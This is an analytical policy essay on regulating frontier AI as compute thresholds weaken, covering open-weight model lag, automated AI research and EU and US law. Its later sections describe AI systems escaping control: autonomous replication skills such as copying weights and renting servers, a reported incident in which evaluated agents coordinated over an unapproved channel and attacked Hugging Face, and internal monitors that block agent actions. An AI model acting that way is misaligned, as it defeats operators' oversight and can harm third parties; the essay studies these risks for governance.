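*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why regulators liked thresholds. For several years, the main way to improve a model was to pre-train a larger one on more data. Researchers could roughly predict the gain from extra compute, and only a few companies could afford that compute, so regulators knew in advance which companies to watch and roughly what to expect from them. Writing in early 2025, Caputo thought this period might be ending. Companies had reportedly been disappointed by their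 largest pre-training runs, and useful text was limited. He cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens in the world, of which leading models already used about 15 trillion.

Developers have turned to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

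Part of the improvement comes from further training, which teaches the model to reason well, and part from extra computation at inference. The thresholds don't count the computation at inference. The EU's law refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo thinks regulators would have to stretch that phrase quite far to include reasoning at inference. The law covers "models", but the risk may increasingly come from systems that combine a model with other software.

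Epoch AI also publishes estimates of training compute for many of the models it scores. The table compares six of these estimates with the two thresholds now in law.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 | No | No |
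| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 | No | No |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 to reason. This took about a fifth more training compute and raised the score by 9 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores about the same as Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the training compute, if the speculative compute estimate for Grok 4 is right. Kimi K2.5 falls below the EU's compute threshold, while GPT-4, which is nearly three years older and scores 22 points lower, is above it. The European Commission could still classify Kimi K2.5 as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but someone would have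 to test those capabilities first.

Inference scaling may still give regulators one advantage. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only after a great deal of reasoning, its user may need a large cluster that the authorities already monitor. Current costs suggest that cyberattacks at the level open models have reached are unlikely to require such a cluster. When AISI let models spend up to 100 million tokens attacking a simulated company network, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

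Fine-tuning can also add capabilities or remove safeguards after release. The EU and California count some fine-tuning towards a model's total training compute, but someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on specialised data may use very little compute and has no reason to report it.

A model can also learn from another model's answers. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft's Phi series, small models trained partly on textbook-style questions that GPT-3.5 had generated. They matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters. More recently, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder. A compute threshold handles this badly because, as in the EU's rules, the total can include the operations used to generate training data but not those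 another company used to train the model that generated the data.

Caputo still thinks compute matters. Reasoning and generating training data both use it, so companies with many chips keep an advantage. He also considers whether many new companies would catch up as pre-training stalled and chips became plentiful. So far, the five largest chip owners have instead increased their share of the hardware.

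He proposes that regulators ask for more transparency, look for new bottlenecks and build their own expertise. If there are too many companies to watch, regulators could follow the methods behind recent progress, which are probably fewer, and assess similar models as a group. They could also attach duties to sensitive data, so that a model trained on biological research data would face closer examination. But he accepts that transparency about selected companies won't be enough if small models become capable of serious harm.

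### How long a closed model stays ahead

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better. The test is lenient because an open model counts as caught up if it beats the older closed model in only 5% of statistical resamples. If the open model's central score must be higher than the closed model's, the lag becomes six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year.

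The true lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Some companies with closed models also don't release their best ones.

AISI found that open models lagged four to seven months behind the best models at cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. One of these attacks, a 32-step break-in across about 20 machines, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

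AISI also warned that the result doesn't show how soon open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. Later tests suggest this will take longer. That July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. On the simulated attack reported by TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. The methods differ, so these figures don't prove the gap has widened again, but they give no sign that it is about to close.

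The largest open models still need several data-centre chips, but smaller ones, which take somewhat longer to match the frontier, run on ordinary equipment. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0 32B, released by LG in July 2025, answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, against 75% for OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical work may be longer. Even so, after a modest delay, monitoring inference would require monitoring gaming computers.

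These lags are much shorter than the earlier estimates for hidden training. At Ho's central rate, the owner of the 16-chip cluster would need 3.7 years, while someone who downloads a model might wait about half a year. Open release or theft is therefore likely to put a dangerous capability beyond a government's control well before anyone trains it in secret, unless open developers choose not to release it or a government stops them.

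This limits what a rule on the leading developers can achieve by itself. A law that requires those companies to test for dangerous knowledge, block harmful requests and report suspicious users would protect the public until an open model without those safeguards reached the same level. If the law instead made the leaders stop at their present level, open developers would probably catch up within a year and could then overtake them, although the open developers would advance more slowly without a leader to learn from.

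Regulation could include the followers, which are mostly known companies. A government can write to Moonshot or Z.ai as easily as to OpenAI if it has authority over them, but a compute threshold is a poor way to find them. By the earlier estimate of what an H100 can do, Kimi K2.5 took about as much compute as 450 H100s supply in a year, fewer than the 750 at which the American rule on rented chips begins. Lowering the legal threshold to 10^24 FLOP would cover it but still miss gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP and runs on a gaming card. The most capable open models of 2026 also come largely from China, where American and European duties have limited force. A treaty could ban new open-weight releases. Even in the United States, the White House's voluntary framework doesn't yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the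 frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Regulating what people do with models

Some writers think governments should stop trying to control who has capable models. Jeremy Howard (2023) argues this at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay he wrote in reply to a proposal to license frontier development. Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build AI models.

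He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can't be made useful for everything except harm. A regulator who insists on a safe model can therefore only keep the weights from the public and let people use a restricted service. The few people with full access then have far more power than everyone else, and if AI becomes as powerful as the proposal's supporters fear, others will do whatever they can to get the same access. They can bribe or blackmail an employee for a copy. They can also train their own model. GPT-4 may have cost roughly $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. He argues that limits on compute won't stop people either, because gamers could pool their graphics cards over the internet, and preventing that would mean policing personal computers. Regulation would then concentrate power without preventing misuse, and that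 concentration may be impossible to undo.

Howard would regulate use instead. Someone who does harm with a model would be liable for it. The toolmaker normally would not be liable unless it had been negligent or had clearly contributed to the harm. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need an audit first. Governments would also protect places where someone could turn a digital plan into physical harm, such as chemical laboratories. Open models would let many more experts look for threats and work on defences.

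Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) without assuming that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adjust. They favour resilience over non-proliferation and want most defences to sit outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and links, and its filter works whichever model wrote the message.

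In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments should use this buffer to prepare, because trying to stop the spread altogether would be unrealistic and would require intrusive control. Pilz and colleagues proposed much the same use of leading developers' head start, and AISI describes the time open-weight models take to catch up as preparation time for defenders.

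The argument is strong because these measures keep working after a model is released. Filtering email, fixing software and screening DNA orders work regardless of how much compute the model took to train or who has its weights. They also protect against people who don't use AI, so a government wastes little if the feared capability never arrives.

Howard's case against controlling development is weaker than his case for these measures. Decentralised training runs are still far smaller than frontier ones, so gamers who pool their graphics cards are not yet much of a threat to a compute limit. Development can also cause harm. Howard claims it can't, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, but developers use their models during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, during an evaluation. A rule that applied only when a company put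 a product on the market would have come too late.

Liability would work in fewer cases than Howard suggests. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that legal penalties barely affect criminals and hostile states. No court could make an offender pay for an epidemic. A legislature could make developers liable for harm done with weights they release, which would give them a reason to hold back a dangerous model. But that would be a control on release, so Howard's objection to restricting access would apply.

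### When defence takes longer than the buffer

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can act. Cybersecurity should be one of the easier cases, since defenders can use the same models as attackers and distribute fixes electronically. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the same kind of system could stop millions more attacks.

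But a repair protects people only after they install it. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users could receive the update. This was possible because the fixes were already public and could reveal the flaws. The model produced attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. If prices keep falling at the rate *The Price of Progress* found, the same attack would cost $100 to $200 a year later. Browser makers could respond by publishing fixes only when the update is ready, which seems manageable. Still, the attacks show that finding flaws faster isn't enough if deploying the repairs stays slow.

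Many organisations adapt much more slowly than a browser company. In The Next Web, a critic of Delangue's view named Papadatos points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. TechInformed quotes AISI and CAISI's judgement that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone directs it and gives it a way into the network. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so these tests are weak evidence about well-protected targets. Small organisations without security staff are closer to the test conditions and are also the least likely to make good use of a six-month warning.

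Biological harm is a harder test. Howard raises the possibility that someone could make a dangerous pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer. He concedes that securing every such machine would be a big job, but argues that it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. He may be right about the total effort, but time matters more here. Replacing or modifying laboratories' existing equipment could take years, and so could developing a vaccine and producing enough of it. An open-weight lag of four to seven months would be much shorter than that. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for biological design, and AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other capabilities, so the lag for biology could be longer or shorter.

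Defenders can start work before the buffer begins. If a defence takes five years to build and public access follows the frontier by six months, the work has to begin four and a half years before the first model reaches the capability, when nobody can be certain that one will. A cheap measure such as screening DNA orders is easy to justify that early, but a costly one may not be. If a society hasn't prepared in time, rules on use can't replace the missing defences. Governments would then have to delay the first dangerous model, or persuade every developer who could match it, including those in other countries, to keep the weights closed.

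## AI that does AI research or acts on its own

The estimates so far assume that people invent better training methods and decide where each model runs. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving algorithms, the compute needed for a dangerous capability will fall faster and the crossing point will come sooner. And if a system could obtain computing power for itself and keep running against its operators' wishes, there might be no company or person who could carry out a government's order to shut it down.

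### How faster research moves the crossing point

Doubling the pace of research squares the yearly rate a in the earlier formula for the crossing point, ln(C/U) / ln(a), because two years of progress then fit into one. A rate of 6 becomes 36, so the hidden cluster of 16 H100s needs 2.4 years instead of 4.8 to reach a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today.

The pace could also keep rising. Suppose it climbs smoothly and doubles every year, and let t₀ be the time the crossing would have taken at the starting pace. The crossing then comes after

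t = ln(1 + t₀ × ln 2) / ln 2

years. A starting rate of 3 gives 2.7 years instead of 7.8, and a starting rate of 10 gives 1.8 instead of 3.7. Under that assumption, the disagreement about today's rate matters much less, because even the low estimate leads to a crossing within three years.

These figures apply only if the owner of the hidden cluster learns the new methods as fast as the leading companies discover them. A company that automates its research may keep the results secret, and it may have fewer employees who could take them elsewhere. The owner could run AI researchers on the hidden cluster, but its 16 chips would hold only a few copies of a large model and could not train anything while running them. Small developers would benefit more if someone released a model that could do research, or published what such a model had found.

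Barnett argues that automating AI research would also make restrictions on human researchers far less effective. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government that wanted to limit research could track and interview them, and a state that recruited many of them into a secret programme would risk being noticed. A model that did their work could make rapid progress through inference alone, so its operator would not need a large training run or a team of well-known scientists. Barnett also expects companies to have especially strong incentives to build such a model, because its danger is less obvious than that of a model that can cause harm directly.

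### What the companies report

Outsiders know little about how much research AI already does. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a human. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction at AL3, and most of the work under a person's broad instruction and oversight at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads". Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at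 AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It put none at AL5, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

The rise is large, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude, Anthropic's model, leads a quarter of the tasks but people still take as long to check the results, research may hardly speed up. Anthropic rated the tasks using internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that the field has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

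The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Such a system could save researchers a lot of time, but a regulator could still find the people who direct it.

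Tests of individual skills also show fast improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model tries to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. In another Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. But Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's report doesn't separate the gains from AI's work on AI from the gains from more compute, more data and human research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, called the report a "bait and switch" because it showed people coding faster, not a system improving itself.

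The best outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do. The assessment drew on extensive non-public data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

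In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If the developer and an assessor with unusual access can disagree about whether models have crossed a threshold, a government that relies on public reports is unlikely to be able to resolve the question.

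### Can the loop sustain itself?

AI that speeds up research can lead to better AI, which speeds up research again. Whether this loop strengthens or fades depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers, the amount of training compute and other outside inputs stay constant.

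In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may not, because each improvement can be harder to find than the last. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. An acceleration could also begin before AI research is fully automated.

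Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

The first is how much algorithmic efficiency improves, in the long run, for a given proportional increase in research effort. Ho and Besiroglu's team estimates that efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and research effort has also grown about threefold a year, so the paper sets this quantity at 1. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores rise by about 6.5 points each time training compute increases by a factor of e, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. The paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

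The second quantity is how much a one-point gain in capability raises research productivity. For the loop to sustain itself, that increase must be large enough to produce at least one more point. Since 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15, it must be at least about 15% per point.

To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the older model gave engineers no clear benefit and took a fourfold productivity gain for recent models from a survey of Anthropic's staff. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the required 15%. Meeting the condition would have required about a ninefold gain.

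The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Cunningham and colleagues also think the survey overstates the gain, which strengthens their negative result. They add that engineering is only part of research, so a fourfold gain on engineering tasks would mean a smaller gain overall.

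But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Ho's more recent estimate is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year once post-training is included. If research effort still grew threefold a year, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which is below the 9% estimate. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort has been growing more than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation helps identify what companies would need to disclose, but it can't yet show that the loop is safely below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call it very rough and think the effect of capability on research has been increasing.

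The crossing point could also move a long way without a self-sustaining loop. METR thought Anthropic's February risk report had missed a related possibility, a substantial acceleration before full automation. A single, permanent doubling of the pace would halve every time in the earlier table, even if the loop then faded. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 METR survey on a larger change, a tripling by 2029 in the growth rate of effective compute (the amount of training compute combined with the efficiency of the methods). The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave it 8%.

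### How scarce chips could hold research back

New training methods have to be tested, and tests take compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and only 10% on the final training of models it released. AI could produce far more ideas than a company has the chips to test.

Suppose experiments take up half the time of a research project and people spend the other half thinking and writing code. If AI did the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project would take 55% as long, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the pace would only double, so a could rise from 6 to at most 36 unless researchers also obtained more chips or learned to run fewer experiments.

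This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining step limits the gain from speeding up the others. At Anthropic, human review became the constraint on programming as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Later figures from the company suggest that human attention is still scarce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026, agents were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them, but spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. People could remove this limit by letting agents proceed without approval, but that would reduce oversight and wouldn't fix a shortage of chips.

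The shortage matters less if more thinking can replace experiments. A better researcher might need fewer experiments by choosing the right ones first. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate whether this substitution is possible from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. The earlier count of 36 training improvements gives some reason to doubt that the shortage sets a firm limit, but it left out failed attempts and larger tests, which would take up all of a company's chips if AI proposed thousands of ideas.

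AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network. If two parts of a training run take equal compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by only about half. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Improvements like these would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which ends when the parts AI hasn't improved become the bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past progress to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which would have taken a lot of compute to check at full scale.

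Cunningham and colleagues illustrate their finding about scale with an extreme model in which each advance in methods helps only developers whose training runs are large enough to use it. Someone with a fixed amount of compute would soon stop benefiting, however many methods AI discovered. Leading companies could keep benefiting by spending their growing revenue on more chips, but a hidden cluster that grew this way would become easier to find. If reality is anything like this model, automated research would widen the leaders' advantage and do much less to bring the crossing point forward.

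A government that wanted to slow automated research would therefore do better to limit chips than to monitor researchers, if experiments are the bottleneck. Otherwise, a few chips running a good enough model could keep lowering the cost of a dangerous capability, and limits on compute would weaken just as limits on people did.

Faster research may not affect all dangers equally. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is likely to appear first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software. Finding a flaw in a program is one such task, because the attack either works or fails. Designing a pathogen is harder to check without a laboratory. The crossing point for cyberattacks could therefore come years earlier, while the one for biological weapons shifts much less.

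### Systems that run without permission

The hidden clusters considered so far all have owners who could, in principle, turn them off. Researchers also worry about autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a system copies its weights to new servers, acquires the computing resources to run there, and adjusts to attempts to shut it down. Barnett lists releasing such a system among the pathways that are almost impossible to reverse, but only if the system is also catastrophically dangerous. A weak system might spread widely and be little more than a nuisance.

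To spread, an AI system has to obtain copies of its weights, find chips to run on, pay for them or take them, and stay there undetected. AISI tested these skills separately in *RepliBench* (2025). The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. When AISI used only the hardest version of each, that fell to 9 of 20. The models could rent servers from cloud companies and copy weights out of simple security set-ups, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that kept running reliably. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but might soon if they improved in those areas or had human help.

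A model that succeeds at separate tasks may still fail to complete the whole sequence, since one failure can end the attempt. If a model succeeds at each step of a ten-step plan 80% of the time, it completes the plan only about 11% of the time. The tests also measured ability, not whether a model would try. However, Cunningham and colleagues place Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16 points below Opus 4.8, so the weaknesses AISI found in early 2025 are poor evidence about current systems.

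Whether copies spread or die out would depend on how quickly people found them. Suppose that each copy sets up another every ten days on average. If defenders remove each copy after an average of five days, the population shrinks. If they take twenty, it doubles about every two weeks. This example is only an illustration, but it shows why quick detection and identity checks at cloud companies would help even if neither worked every time. Model size matters too. A system that runs on a gaming card has millions of places to run, while one that needs several data-centre chips has relatively few, and cloud companies keep records of who rents most of those.

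### What the 2026 incidents showed about detection

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some evidence about how quickly people notice when AI acts on its own. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training.

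METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. The incident showed that agents can break out of a test and coordinate in large numbers without being told to. It was not a case of autonomous replication, since nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents were trying to survive or set up copies elsewhere. OpenAI could contain them because it was running the evaluation. An escaped system that had rented its own servers under false names would have no such operator, and a week's delay would give it time to move.

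Companies now monitor their agents more closely than any outsider could. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked over 21,000. A second system reviewed records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated checks. People saw only the 50 or so that this system ranked highest each week.

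A blocked decision may not have been dangerous, and these totals don't include harmful actions that the monitors missed. But the totals do show that people can no longer check agents' work directly and have to trust other AI systems to choose what to show them. OpenAI has promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released the first six in September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Such reports help regulators learn from failures, but only those the company detects and chooses to disclose.

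### If an escaped system had to be stopped by force

Once many copies were running in different countries, shutting down one company's servers would achieve little. Barnett cites a 2025 report by Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, which examines extreme countermeasures such as detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse disrupts electronics on the ground, or trying to shut down the global internet. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded against such a pulse.

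The damage alone would make governments hesitate. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable data centres over a wide area would also damage the power grids and communications that hospitals and food suppliers depend on. Shutting down the internet would stop payments and much ordinary commerce. Copies of the AI already installed on separate machines could keep running until the connection returned. A government would have to be nearly certain that the system threatened something worse, and it would probably have to decide while the evidence was still unclear.

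The measures that help an escaped AI system hide would also limit what it can do. Copies scattered over stolen or rented machines might survive for a long time, but each would have little compute, and they could not easily run the large experiments that research seems to need. To train a much more capable successor, the system could gather many chips and a lot of electricity in one place, but this would expose it to the same monitoring that governments use to find human developers. Otherwise, it would have to train efficiently across thousands of small sites. That depends on progress in decentralised training, which an AI that does research might itself speed up.

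## Whether laws and agencies can keep pace

How long a rule remains useful also depends on how quickly governments revise it. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of *a* each year and a government takes *d* years to respond, the compute needed will have fallen by a factor of *a^d* before the new rule applies. For a delay of 18 months, that factor is about 5 if *a* is 3, and about 32 if *a* is 10, which is Ho's central estimate.

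### Two theories of why control comes late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and other industries rely on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised governments to prefer choices that would be cheap to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

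The "pacing problem", a term associated with the American legal scholar Gary Marchant, is that technology improves continuously while legislatures, agencies and courts take years over each step, so the gap between them widens. Under this theory, regulators would have trouble even when everyone agrees about the harm, whereas on Collingridge's account even a very fast legislature would struggle because it wouldn't know what to forbid.

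Both predictions have failed in some cases. Companies had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, for more than forty years when chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. By then the industry was well established, which Collingridge thought would make it hardest to change. Governments still adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and rich countries had almost entirely stopped producing CFCs by 1996. The treaty also lets members tighten limits on gases it already covers without ratifying a new agreement, which reduces the pacing problem.

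Regulators caught up with CFCs partly because few companies made them and substitutes were available. AI chips also come from a few companies. But thirteen years passed between the warning about CFCs and the treaty, and even if the compute needed for a given AI capability fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 1.6 million-fold in that time. The supply of CFCs also ran down once factories stopped making them, whereas people can keep copying a released model after its developer has closed.

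The pacing problem also matters less where an older, general law already covers the harm. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which it could do without an AI statute. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

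### What the European Union can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request access to them. It can also restrict a model's market access and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

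The AI Office used these powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. In one, the office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

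The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each company in the training-data inquiry alone. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the law can keep up with AI because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and a scientific panel of 60 experts advises on them, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarises, who include several civil-society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, are less confident. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check these, including how much compute a developer used.

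The Commission can change the compute threshold more easily than most of the AI Act. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. If the Commission took a year to prepare the act, the change would take up to 18 months, the delay in the example above. The Commission could allow for this delay by setting the threshold lower than it currently needs to be, or by amending it more often. The text of the law can therefore keep pace, but each reduction would bring in more developers, and 36 people would have to evaluate their models.

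The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, show how regulation can be delayed when the supporting institutions aren't ready. The rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In general, systems already on the market before the new dates will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. Companies therefore have 16 more months to sell systems that the rules may never reach, which is close to the entrenchment Collingridge described.

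The same amending law banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the law entered into force. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps under a separate law on digital services. Legislators could act quickly because the harm was easy to recognise and the ban did not depend on a new technical standard, neither of which is true of a rule against models that could help design a pathogen.

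### State laws and federal pre-emption in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. States have passed laws, while the federal government has tried to limit those laws and has asked companies for voluntary commitments.

| Measure | Main content | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks; reports of serious incidents within 15 days | In force |
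| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties and an outside audit | Passed |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Covers developers training above 10^26 operations; would limit state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | A co-sponsor is rewriting it |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside auditors and board review | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

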